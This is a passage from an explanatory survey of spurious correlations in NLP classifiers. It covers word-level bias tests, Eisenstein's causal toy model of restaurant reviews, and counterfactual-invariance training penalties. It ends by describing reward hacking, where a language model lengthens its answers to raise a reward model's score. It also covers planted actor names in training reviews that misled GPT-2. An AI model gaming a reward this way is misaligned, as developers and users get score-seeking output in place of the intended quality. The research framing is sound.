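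Researchers can also use the test to check whether a repair has worked, such as having people edit existing texts slightly and label them again. Under strong assumptions of independence, Gardner and colleagues prove that this removes a word's bias only if the data had no bias to begin with, the editors add or remove the word every time, or the edits change the label half the time. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all words then passed the test. For the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews looked no better than the originals. The formula suggests that this is because reversing every label while leaving a word in place only reverses the word's bias. If 56% of the original reviews with the word are positive, 56% of the edited reviews with it are negative.

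### Where balancing should stop

*Balancing* a dataset means adding, removing or reweighting examples until chosen features no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing, starting with the four texts above, which are balanced for single words. A model can classify all four correctly by memorising pairs, such as "very good" for positive. It will then misclassify "not very good" and have to guess the label of "good" by itself. If "good" is spurious because context can reverse it, then so is "very good", and the pairs need balancing too.

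The same reasoning applies to phrases of three words, four words, and so on up to whole texts. If someone balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, every complete text occurs equally often with each label, and there is nothing left to learn. In the example, "very good" would have to be negative as often as positive. Gardner and colleagues wanted balance only for simple features, and they admitted that the choice of what counts as simple is "somewhat arbitrary". But their argument from context gives no reason to stop at single words, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any stopping point would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave something to learn.

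Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing a dataset is desirable. Readers need default assumptions because texts leave so much unsaid, and a perfectly balanced dataset would contain none. For example, people asked who the president of the United States is name the current one unless the context points to another year or to a television series. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, though not always. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as a link between a profession and a gender, which they do not want models to use as defaults. Instead of balancing, they would rather train models on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let them decline to answer when the text is unclear. They gave a sentiment model a sentence saying that a film was, to the writer's "great surprise", different from what the writer had expected. The model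 called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, although it doesn't say whether the surprise was pleasant.

This second objection is stronger against balanced training data than against balanced tests. It may be reasonable to test a model on cases where the usual defaults fail, without objecting to the model having learned them. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for evaluating models and, "presumably", also for training them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add that a model should depend on some single words, such as negations, because people have to.

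The disagreement is partly over what "spurious" means. Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish correlations that exist for no good reason, like the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI, from correlations that fail to hold in new contexts. Eisenstein describes these two senses as non-causal and non-robust. The link between "amazing" and praise exists for a good reason, so it isn't spurious in the first sense, but it may be spurious in the second because it can mislead a model about a sarcastic review. Schwartz and Stanovsky find both senses somewhat subjective, since someone must decide which reasons are good or how much failure is too much. They list the view of Gardner and colleagues as a third definition, which avoids those decisions by counting every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

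The paper by Serrano and colleagues is the closest thing to a reply, since Dodge and Smith co-wrote both it and Gardner's paper. Serrano and colleagues apply the claim only to natural language inference and the detection of duplicate questions, where they consider it "relatively uncontroversial". They leave out film reviews, the main example in 2021, but do not say that the earlier claim was wrong. They also agree with Schwartz and Stanovsky that natural language always contains some bias.

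Their experiment supports the first half of the objection. They weighted the training examples to balance the labels for thousands of words at once, then measured the remaining imbalance for words and for pairs of adjacent words. The figures are average gaps between a label's actual share and its balanced share.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
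| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (possible duplicate questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words made the pairs worse in all three datasets. Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP were still more accurate on examples where a word had its usual label, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

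Less ambitious balancing can still help. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the z-test to filter SNLI and a large set of machine-written additions. They filtered by words, pairs of words, sentence length and a few other features they judged irrelevant to the task. Training on the filtered data raised a model's score from 80.3% to 82.8% on test examples chosen to be hard for models given only the hypothesis. Its score on the ordinary test fell from 90.5% to 88.1%, as expected if some of the original score came from the artefacts.

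### A screening test in recent work

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have kept the test but mostly treat a failure as grounds for suspicion. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and did not find predictiveness alone among the reasons for calling a correlation spurious. The most common reasons were that the correlation fails to generalise (44% of papers) and that it is irrelevant to the task (36%). Only 4% used a causal definition.

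Some papers report the test's results as a sign of a benchmark's quality. *ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reasoning about other people's mental states, reports that 1.16% of its words correlate with right or wrong answers, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three other benchmarks. It counts a word as correlated if its z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, a far lower threshold than the roughly 5 used by Gardner and colleagues. Even in a benchmark with no bias, about one common word in twenty would pass the lower threshold by chance, so these percentages are weak evidence of bias in any of the four.

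*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Given only six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, a simple classifier told true answers from false ones 69% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues cut the benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476, after which the classifier did barely better than chance. They credit Gardner and colleagues with defining artefacts as features that predict the label without being relevant to the competence under test, but the original definition did not mention relevance. The difference matters because, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, the right response to a misconception is often a denial. They removed the imbalance in surface features anyway, because they thought a general test of truthfulness should not make true answers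 so easy to predict from such features.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as any attribute that changes the probability of a label, much like Eisenstein's restatement of the condition, but they use this definition only to select candidate features. They then use a language model to edit each candidate out of a text while trying to preserve the text's meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction shifts. Of ten features that passed their statistical filter in an inference dataset, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. On film reviews, they found no feature that the classifiers relied on. Their method assumes that removing a feature leaves the true label unchanged, which can't be established by counting words and labels.

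## The view that a spurious feature predicts a label that would not change with it

Eisenstein defines spurious correlation in Simon's sense as "informativeness despite counterfactual invariance". The feature predicts the label, but changing the feature would not change any example's label. Gardner and colleagues treat it as sufficient that the feature predicts the label.

Eisenstein restates Simon's definition, which concerns coefficients in linear equations, in terms of probabilities and individual examples. For Simon's equations, the two versions of the causal condition are equivalent. In y = b z + c x + u_y, raising x by one unit while holding z and the error fixed changes y by c in every case, so if c is zero, y would be the same whatever value x took. Eisenstein's version also covers nonlinear relations. This is necessary for text, because "wasn't" reverses whatever adjective follows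 it rather than lowering a review's sentiment by a fixed amount.

Other researchers use a similar pair of conditions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies classifiers that look for a concept in a neural network's internal activity. It counts a feature as spuriously correlated with the concept if the feature predicts the concept but is "not causally necessary for it". Bell and Wang write that in statistics a "spurious" correlation usually means one without a causal relation. Their example is the correlation between the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

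### Reviews made of three phrases

Eisenstein works out the consequences with a toy model of restaurant reviews. Every review is one sentence made of three phrases:

- X₁, the target, such as "the pizza" or "the sushi"
- X₂, the *copula*, a verb that links the target to its description, such as "was" or "wasn't"
- X₃, the adjective, such as "delicious" or "disappointing"

Each review has two labels. Y is its sentiment, positive or negative, and D is the dish it is about. (Eisenstein writes Z for the dish.) The causal model has four equations:

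- U := N_U
- (X₁, X₂, X₃) := f_X(U, N_X)
- D := f_D(X₁, N_D)
- Y := f_Y(X₂, X₃, N_Y)

U is a background variable that affects the text. The last equation contains the copula and the adjective but not the target, so changing the target cannot change the sentiment. This is an assumption about how reviews work, which Eisenstein makes before looking at any word counts. He also assumes that the text causes the labels, as when an annotator reads a review and then marks it positive, though he acknowledges that a writer's opinion could equally cause the text.

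The function f_X is a *probabilistic context-free grammar*. This is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols or with words, in which each rule has a probability. The first rule chooses a dish and a sentiment together:

| Choice | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, praise | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Sushi, complaint | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza, complaint | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
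| Sushi, praise | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

The parameter α runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the dish and the sentiment are associated. The noise term N_X, a random number between 0 and 1, determines which row is selected. With α = 0.6, any value below 0.4 selects the first row, any value from 0.4 up to 0.8 selects the second, and so on. Further rules then turn the selected row into words.

In Eisenstein's model, the words in a review make its label likely but don't determine it. The arithmetic is simpler if they do, so suppose that a review is positive if it contains "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative if it contains "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious".

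### Exchanging pizza for sushi

With α = 0.6, a collection of 100 reviews contains 50 about pizza, 40 of them positive, and 50 about sushi, 10 of them positive. P(positive | pizza) is 0.8 and P(positive | sushi) is 0.2, compared with 0.5 overall. The target helps predict the sentiment, and the correlation between them equals α, 0.6.

Now take one review, "The pizza was delicious", and replace "pizza" with "sushi". The copula and the adjective are the same as before, so the review is still positive. The same goes for the other 99. If an editor changes every target to sushi, the collection still has 50 positive reviews:

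- P(positive | sushi) = 0.2, but P(positive | do(X₁ := sushi)) = 0.5

The target in a review sentence is evidence about the rest of the sentence only when the reviewer chose it, not when an editor did, just as a barometer needle is no longer evidence about the weather once it is taped in place.

A single equation produces all three phrases, so the kind of edit matters. Intervening on the target means overwriting one phrase and leaving the other two unchanged. Generating a new review about sushi from the grammar is a different operation, and it would produce a complaint four times out of five.

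The correlation comes from the way in which the phrases occur together. To find the probability of a positive review for a given target, we add up over all combinations of copula and adjective:

P(Y | X₁) = Σ P(Y | X₂, X₃) · P(X₂, X₃ | X₁)

The first factor is the same for both dishes, since "was delicious" is praise whatever it describes. The second differs, because 80% of the pizza reviews contain one of the two positive combinations and only 20% of the sushi reviews do. The first grammar rule acts as a common cause of the target and the other phrases. The correlation can arise simply because reviewers like pizza better than sushi, even if annotators are careful. Eisenstein therefore objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to annotators' biases.

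A predictor that uses only the target, labeling pizza reviews positive and sushi reviews negative, is right on 80 of the 100. Its accuracy is (1 + α)/2, so in a town where people prefer sushi to pizza and α is −0.6, it falls to 20%, much worse than guessing. A predictor that uses the copula and the adjective is always right in both places. Eisenstein expects failures like the first predictor's to be common, on the principle that a change of setting usually alters a few mechanisms and leaves the others alone.

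A model may use the target, here the dish, even though the other two phrases determine the label, because it has to combine those two correctly and a single phrase may be easier to learn. Suppose that 30% of positive reviews and 30% of negative reviews contain "wasn't". The adjective alone then gives the right answer 70% of the time and the target alone 80%, so a model that hasn't learned to handle negation does better by relying on the target.

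The same phrase can be spurious for one label and not for another. "The pizza" determines the dish but is spurious for the sentiment. "Delicious" is spurious for the dish, although it affects the sentiment. If nobody used negation, 80% of the reviews containing "delicious" would be about pizza, but replacing the word would not change what the reviewer had eaten.

Someone who collects reviews could make α zero by including equal numbers of positive and negative pizza reviews. The dish would then no longer predict the sentiment, and the adjective would no longer predict the dish. "Delicious" would still predict positive sentiment, because the choice of dishes doesn't affect that link. Eisenstein's definition thus covers only the correlations that this kind of balancing removes, while Gardner and colleagues would want the word "delicious" balanced as well.

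A correlation that varies from one collection to another need not be spurious under this definition. The survey by Feder, Eisenstein and colleagues gives the example of "boring", which might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. A model trained on book reviews would then give the word the wrong weight in reviews of kitchen appliances. The survey does not call this correlation spurious, because the word directly affects the label.

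### Words that matter but predict nothing

The dish is informative although the sentiment doesn't depend on it. To produce the opposite case, Eisenstein adds two rules for turning a planned sentiment into words. A positive review uses a plain copula with a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated copula with a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative review uses a plain copula with a negative adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated copula with a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). So β₊ and β₋ are the proportions of positive and negative reviews without negation.

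When half the reviews are positive, the probabilities given a single phrase are

- P(positive | "was") = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)
- P(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

The first is one half when β₊ = β₋, and the second is one half when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Three examples follow, each with 100 reviews.

| | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.9 | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 | β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was delicious" (positive) | 45 | 45 | 25 |
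| "wasn't disappointing" (positive) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| "was disappointing" (negative) | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| "wasn't delicious" (negative) | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| P(positive given "was") | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(positive given "delicious") | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 0.9 and 0.9, people rarely use negation, and they use it as often in praise as in complaints, so only the adjective is informative. At 0.9 and 0.1, reviewers who dislike their food are usually too polite to call it disappointing, so they write that it wasn't delicious. "Delicious" then appears equally often in praise and complaints, and only the copula is informative. At 0.5 and 0.5, neither the adjective nor the copula is informative by itself.

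In all three settings, changing "was" to "wasn't" or "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every review, so the label is never counterfactually invariant to either phrase. The last setting is an exclusive-or, like Schwartz and Stanovsky's four texts. Eisenstein notes that Judea Pearl had already discussed this difference between the two kinds of criterion in depth, outside the study of language.

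Feder and colleagues describe two kinds of test, which correspond to changing the target and changing the adjective. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes a small change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses too. A predictor that uses only the target fails both, because its prediction changes when "sushi" replaces "pizza" and stays the same when "disappointing" replaces "delicious".

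The table also supports part of Gardner and colleagues' argument. A predictor that reads only the adjective is right 90% of the time in the first setting and 50% in the second, even though the adjective is a cause of the label. Its accuracy in the first setting depended on negation being rare. Eisenstein writes that correlations that come directly from the causal model are harmful only under more extreme shifts, in which the features change their meaning. That is true of his example, the target phrase and the dish, because the phrase alone determines the dish. The claim is too strong for the adjective, whose correlation with the sentiment depends on β₊ and β₋. Like α, these describe reviewers' habits, which could change without any word changing its meaning.

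### Three ways for a phrase to become informative

In the toy model, each phrase is uninformative about the sentiment only under a condition of its own.

| Phrase | Uninformative if | What makes it informative otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | α = 0 | Reviewers prefer one dish |
| Copula | β₊ = β₋ | Reviewers use negation more in praise or in complaints |
| Adjective | β₊ = 1 − β₋ | Negation does not balance out the adjective's usual meaning |

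Eisenstein describes the first two sources as confounding, because the plan behind a review influences the target, the copula and the final sentiment. But the copula also affects the sentiment, so by his definition only the first source produces a spurious correlation.

The conditions in the table become less plausible from top to bottom. The first could hold if people had no preference between the dishes. For the third to hold, reviewers would have to write "delicious" as often when complaining as when praising. All three hold only when α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 0.5, which would mean that half of the satisfied customers write that their food wasn't disappointing. A larger grammar has more rules and so more conditions, which is why Eisenstein expects real text almost never to meet them all. This part of his argument uses only the grammar's probabilities, so someone who rejects his causal model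 can still accept it.

If nearly every word is informative, the fact that a given word is informative says little about whether anything is wrong with it. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

| | Sentiment would not change with the phrase | Sentiment would change |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase is informative | "The pizza" when α = 0.6 | "Delicious" at 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Phrase is uninformative | "The pizza" when α = 0 | "Delicious" at 0.5 and 0.5 |

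Only the top left case is spurious in Eisenstein's sense. He concludes that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation, so the word-by-word test of Gardner and colleagues can only identify candidates.

Even when used only to find candidates, the test can miss spurious features that are informative only in combination. Suppose that the reviews also mention the meal, and that people like pizza at lunch and sushi at dinner but not the other way round. Half of the pizza reviews are positive, and so are half of the lunch reviews, so neither word is informative alone. Together they predict the sentiment perfectly, yet changing either word in a finished review would not change its sentiment. A model could learn the combination and fail on reviews by people with other tastes, and a test of single words would not flag either word. Counting "pizza at lunch" as one feature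 solves the problem but raises again the question of which combinations to count, which Eisenstein leaves open.

### Actors' names in film reviews

Nobody is likely to write down a causal model that covers every English sentence, so Eisenstein proposes partial models, in which someone who knows the task states a few things that should not affect the label. For example, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the identities of the actors in the film, though not independent of them, because some actors appear in better films than others and their names therefore predict praise. He argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such domain knowledge.

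In this example, whether the sentiment would change with the actor depends on how the actor is changed. If the producers had cast a different actor, the film might have been better and the review kinder, so the actor does affect the sentiment in a model that includes the making of the film. The invariance holds only for a smaller intervention, which replaces the name in a finished review and leaves the rest of the text alone. Even then, the sentiment can change if the name is part of a comparison. Saying that a newcomer "acts like Meryl Streep" is a compliment, but with certain other names it would be an insult. Eisenstein's wording avoids this case because it mentions only actors in the film, but a program that replaces every name in a text would not.

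Researchers had noticed the problem with names before he wrote. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews. It gave a positive weight to "spielberg", for the director Steven Spielberg, and a negative weight to "seagal", for the martial-arts film actor Steven Seagal. The weight on "seagal" was larger than that on "failure". Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the sentence's label. Two annotators who sorted words by this rule agreed on 96% of them.

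Wang and Culotta then tried to extend these judgments automatically. For each sentence containing a word, they looked for another sentence with a similar context but a different word in its place, and compared the labels. A positive sentence with "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "it's rare to see a movie that", which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A positive sentence about the direction of Spielberg matched another positive one about the direction of someone called Kevin, which suggests that "spielberg" does not affect the label.

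The matched sentences come from different reviews, though, so something else in them may account for their labels. Because good matches are often missing, Wang and Culotta did not rely on the comparison alone. They trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had already sorted into spurious and genuine, with the quality of the matches among its inputs. Given one word of each kind, this classifier would rank them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. The method therefore needs human judgments about a few hundred words, which it extends to many more.

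Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created the correlation themselves. They chose two actors arbitrarily and put one actor's name into some of the positive film reviews in the training set and the other's into some of the negative ones. They altered about 75 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews, and tested it on about 10,000 others, each with its original actor and with each of the two planted names.

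| Actor named in the test review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in positive training reviews | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| Original actor | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| Planted in negative training reviews | 54.3% | 87.4% |

Replacing the original name with the misleading one lowered the model's accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. The misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points in a further test where the association was imperfect. In that test, each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and 80% of those reviews had the name's usual label, which is how often pizza goes with praise when α = 0.6.

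Because Eshuijs and colleagues chose the actors arbitrarily and changed only the names, there is little reason to doubt that the true sentiment stayed the same. Researchers have to be more careful when they change the names of real people in news sentences. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European newspapers and asked seven language models for the sentiment towards the person named. This is Eisenstein's toy task with real sentences and with the name as the target. They first discarded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical. A sentence about "US President Donald Trump", for example, would mean something quite different with another politician's name in it. For each remaining sentence, they calculated the *entropy*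 of the predictions, which measures how much the answers vary and is zero if a model gives the same answer for every name. The average entropy across sentences was above zero for every model in all six languages.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used another method to ensure that the correct label would not change with the name in a sentence. They had a language model write sentences in which the text around the name is enough to determine the label. If a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", the correct label is "not credible", whichever country it is. Across 1.9 billion predictions from 16 models, the predicted labels shifted with the name, for example in favour of Western and wealthier countries and against right-wing politicians. The shifts were larger in larger models and smaller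 in models trained to follow instructions.

### The copula and the adjective

Eisenstein admits that his two criteria leave out a distinction many people would want to draw between "delicious", which describes quality, and "wasn't", which only reverses what comes after it. A model that learns to associate "wasn't" with complaints seems to have learned the wrong thing, even if the association holds in the data. Much of the interest in spurious correlations in language began with the similar finding that negation words predict the label "contradiction" in natural language inference.

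Neither counterfactual invariance nor informativeness gives a reason to treat the copula differently from the adjective. Changing either phrase reverses the sentiment, so counterfactual invariance doesn't distinguish them. By informativeness, the adjective is spurious among reviewers who rarely use negation and the copula is spurious among the polite reviewers, so the result depends on people's habits, not on what the two phrases do in a sentence. Someone building a dataset can add or remove examples until β₊ = β₋, which makes the copula uninformative, or until β₊ = 1 − β₋, which makes the adjective uninformative, and neither criterion is a basis for choosing between them. If we correct the copula for the polite reviewers by raising β₋ from 0.1 to 0.9, "was" stops predicting praise but "delicious" starts to.

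Eisenstein suggests, without developing the idea, that looking at many tasks together might give a reason to single out the copula. We might prefer each feature to be directly informative about only a few labels. "Delicious" clearly bears on sentiment and little else, but "wasn't" occurs in texts of every kind, so a model that gave it a separate meaning in each task would be learning many separate associations.

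Researchers can single out negation by choosing a different intervention. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs, according to Ravuru and Srivastava. Their edits remove such a word but keep the relation between the two sentences. For example, an editor might change "the shop never opens on Sundays" to "the shop stays closed on Sundays", because just deleting "never" would reverse the meaning. The equivalent edit in the toy model changes "wasn't disappointing" to "was delicious". It changes two phrases at once, and the label stays the same because the second change offsets the first.

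Eisenstein's intervention changes the copula but not the adjective, which reverses the label. The sentiment therefore depends on "wasn't" when we hold the other words fixed, but not when we hold the meaning fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits test whether the wording of a negation affects a model's predictions beyond the effect of its meaning, which is close to the original complaint about inference models. The edits cannot show that the label is invariant to negation in Eisenstein's sense, and Joshi and colleagues argue that neither of Eisenstein's two criteria suits a feature on which the label depends.

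## Training a predictor to ignore the feature

A model trained for accuracy will use an informative feature even if everyone agrees that changing the feature would not change the label. Training adjusts the model to lower its *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels in the training data. The usual losses are lowest when the model predicts P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the whole input. Any part of the input that changes this probability helps to lower the loss, whether or not it affects the label.

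A feature is useless to such a model only if it adds no information to the rest of the input. A forecaster with the exact air pressure from the weather diary gains nothing from the barometer's needle. But if the forecaster's pressure gauge is wrong on one day in five, its forecasts are right on 68% of days with the gauge alone and on 74% with the needle as well. Models that read text can usually gain from such a feature too, because they misread some sentences and because a text rarely contains everything that determines its label.

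Veitch and colleagues therefore require the predictor to be counterfactually invariant to Z, the feature it should ignore: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). In one example, a model predicts from a product review whether shoppers will vote it helpful. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model fails the requirement for Z = sentiment. Imposing the requirement on the forecaster with the faulty gauge would lower its accuracy from 74% back to 68%.

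### The part of a text that sentiment leaves alone

Veitch and colleagues work out what an invariant predictor may use by dividing the input according to its causal relations to Z and Y. In the example of helpful reviews, the topic might affect the votes but not depend on sentiment. The choice of "great" over "bad" depends on sentiment but might not affect the votes. The amount of detail might both depend on sentiment and affect the votes, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write more and readers may find the extra detail helpful.

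A predictor is invariant to sentiment (Z) exactly when it uses only the part of the text that sentiment does not affect. This part, written X_Z^⊥, is whatever information in the review would have been the same with a different sentiment. It need not be a passage or a list of words, and nobody has to be able to identify it. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is well defined if Z is discrete, with values such as positive and negative.

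Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z *purely spurious* if, given Z and the unaffected part, the rest of the text provides no further information about Y. This would be true of the reviews if sentiment affected only the adjectives and shoppers ignored those when voting. It would be false if enthusiasm led reviewers to write in more detail and that detail led to more votes. The label would then not be invariant to sentiment, and an invariant predictor would have to discard useful evidence about detail. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether such a dependence counts as spurious.

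### What invariance implies in ordinary data

An ordinary dataset contains each review with only one sentiment, which rules out checking the requirement directly. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must still satisfy a condition that can be checked in such data, and that the condition depends on how the data arose.

| Causal structure | Condition on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|
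| The text affects the label; Z and Y may share a common cause, but there is no selection | Prediction independent of Z |
| The text affects the label; there may be selection but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | Prediction independent of Z, given Y |
| The label affects the text | Prediction independent of Z, given Y |

*Selection* here means that a case's values of Y and Z affect whether the dataset includes it, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews.

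The last row applies to film reviews if the reviewer first settles on a rating Y and then writes a text to explain it. Let Z be the film's genre. The derivation takes five steps:

1. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that genre does not affect. Call it W.
2. In this causal structure, W depends on the rating and on noise of its own.
3. W can therefore be associated with genre only through the rating. For instance, fans of romantic comedies may rate every film more generously than fans of horror do.
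4. Among reviews with the same rating, only the noise makes W vary, and the noise has nothing to do with genre. So P(W | Y, Z) = P(W | Y).
5. The prediction is a function of W, so P(f(X) | Y, Z) = P(f(X) | Y).

Selecting reviews by rating and genre does not invalidate step 4, because among reviews with the same rating and genre, the selection does not depend on W.

Without the phrase "given Y", the conclusion would be false. Suppose that 80 of 100 comedy reviews are positive and 20 of 100 horror reviews are, and that W points to the right rating 90% of the time in both genres. A predictor that simply follows W gives these results:

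| Genre | Positive reviews it calls positive | Negative reviews it calls positive | All reviews it calls positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74 of 100 |
| Horror | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 26 of 100 |

The predictor never uses genre, and within each rating its results are the same for both genres. But it labels far more comedies than horror films positive, because more comedies are positive. If an engineer wrongly requires predictions to be independent of genre overall, the two figures in the last column must become equal. This can be done either by ignoring W and guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, or by using genre, for example by changing 24 of the comedies' positive predictions to negative and 24 of the horror films' negative predictions to positive. The second method lowers accuracy from 90% to about 67% and makes the prediction depend on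 genre, which the engineer wanted to prevent.

The opposite mistake is possible with the helpfulness votes. Suppose that people who review books are more positive than people who review clothes, and that shoppers also give book reviews more votes for the same quality of writing. An invariant predictor that judges the quality of the writing will then be independent of sentiment overall, but not among reviews with the same number of votes. Among those, the negative reviews are more likely to be about clothes, so they are better written on average than the positive ones. Forcing independence within each level of votes would therefore penalise the predictor for recognising good writing.

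The choice also matters outside text. If Z is a person's sex or race, the two conditions are demographic parity and equalised odds, established definitions of fairness that usually can't both be satisfied. On this account, the causal structure determines which of them counterfactual fairness implies, but Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing between them this way would be ethically sound.

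### Reviews full of "thexxxxx"

To enforce a condition during training, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ · MMD

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different two collections of predictions are. It is the largest difference between a function's average on one collection and its average on the other, over a flexible family of functions, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The *marginal* penalty compares the predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1. The *conditional* penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. The method needs a record of Z for every training example, but no rewritten examples.

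They first tested it with a feature that plainly has no effect on what a customer thinks of a product. In Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, they randomly added the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to very common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted the rating, with one suffix going with high ratings 70% of the time. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, to predict the rating from 13,315 of these reviews. For the *stress test*, they swapped the suffixes in reviews set aside for testing and counted how often the predicted rating changed.

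The reviewers wrote their texts to explain their ratings, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory. The prediction changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Making the marginal penalty strong enough to stabilise the predictions reduced accuracy considerably.

Two further tests used natural text, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. In one, the label was whether a review got enough helpful votes (58,393 training reviews). In the other, it was whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack (157,616 reviews). The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both cases, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the predicted probabilities change less after the replacement. On the clothing data, where the product affects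 the text, the marginal penalty made them change more, as expected from the example of comedy and horror. The matching penalties also improved accuracy on data with a different association between sentiment and label.

The helpfulness data are an imperfect example of a common cause. Veitch and colleagues created the association by setting different vote thresholds for low-rated and high-rated reviews. Two reviews with the same votes but different star ratings could therefore get different labels, so the label is not strictly invariant to the rating. The result still shows that the penalty reduces a model's use of sentiment.

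A penalty can also be too strong. On the inference dataset MNLI, with negation words as Z, a heavily penalized model gave the same answer to every pair of sentences, which made it perfectly invariant to Z but useless as a predictor.

### Independent of the suffix and still changed by it

Independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. A predictor could call a review positive if it has the suffix "xxxxx" and an even number of words, or "yyyyy" and an odd number. If odd and even word counts are equally common for every combination of suffix and rating, the predictor calls half the reviews with each suffix positive, both overall and within each rating. It therefore satisfies both independence conditions, yet swapping the suffix reverses every prediction. This is the same exclusive-or structure as in the example of the hidden coin and the storm.

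Fawkes and Evans calculate how often the output would stay the same after a change in Z in the simplest case, where the output is yes or no and "yes" is equally common for both values of Z. If the output is "yes" half the time, it could stay the same in anywhere from 0 to 100% of cases. If it is "yes" only 10% of the time, it must stay the same in at least 80% of cases. They prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions places any lower limit on this share.

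Accuracy does limit how often a predictor's answer can change with the suffix, which may help to explain why the penalty worked so well on the suffixes. A predictor that is right about 90% of positive reviews with either suffix can change its answer on at most 20% of them when the suffix changes. The predictor that counts words is no better than guessing, so its accuracy sets no such limit. The measured rate of 1.4% is far below 20%, but only the stress test could establish that.

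Veitch and colleagues say the gap can also arise when independence holds by accident, because the training data lack some values of Z or the causal model omits a common cause of Z and the text. They consider the gap a basic limitation of observational data.

### Reward models and long answers

More recent work applies the penalty to *reward models*, which score the answers of a language model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score r. The usual assumption is that

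P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to score length, and the language model can raise its score by writing more. *Reward hacking* is the general name for getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that the scores rose strongly with length.

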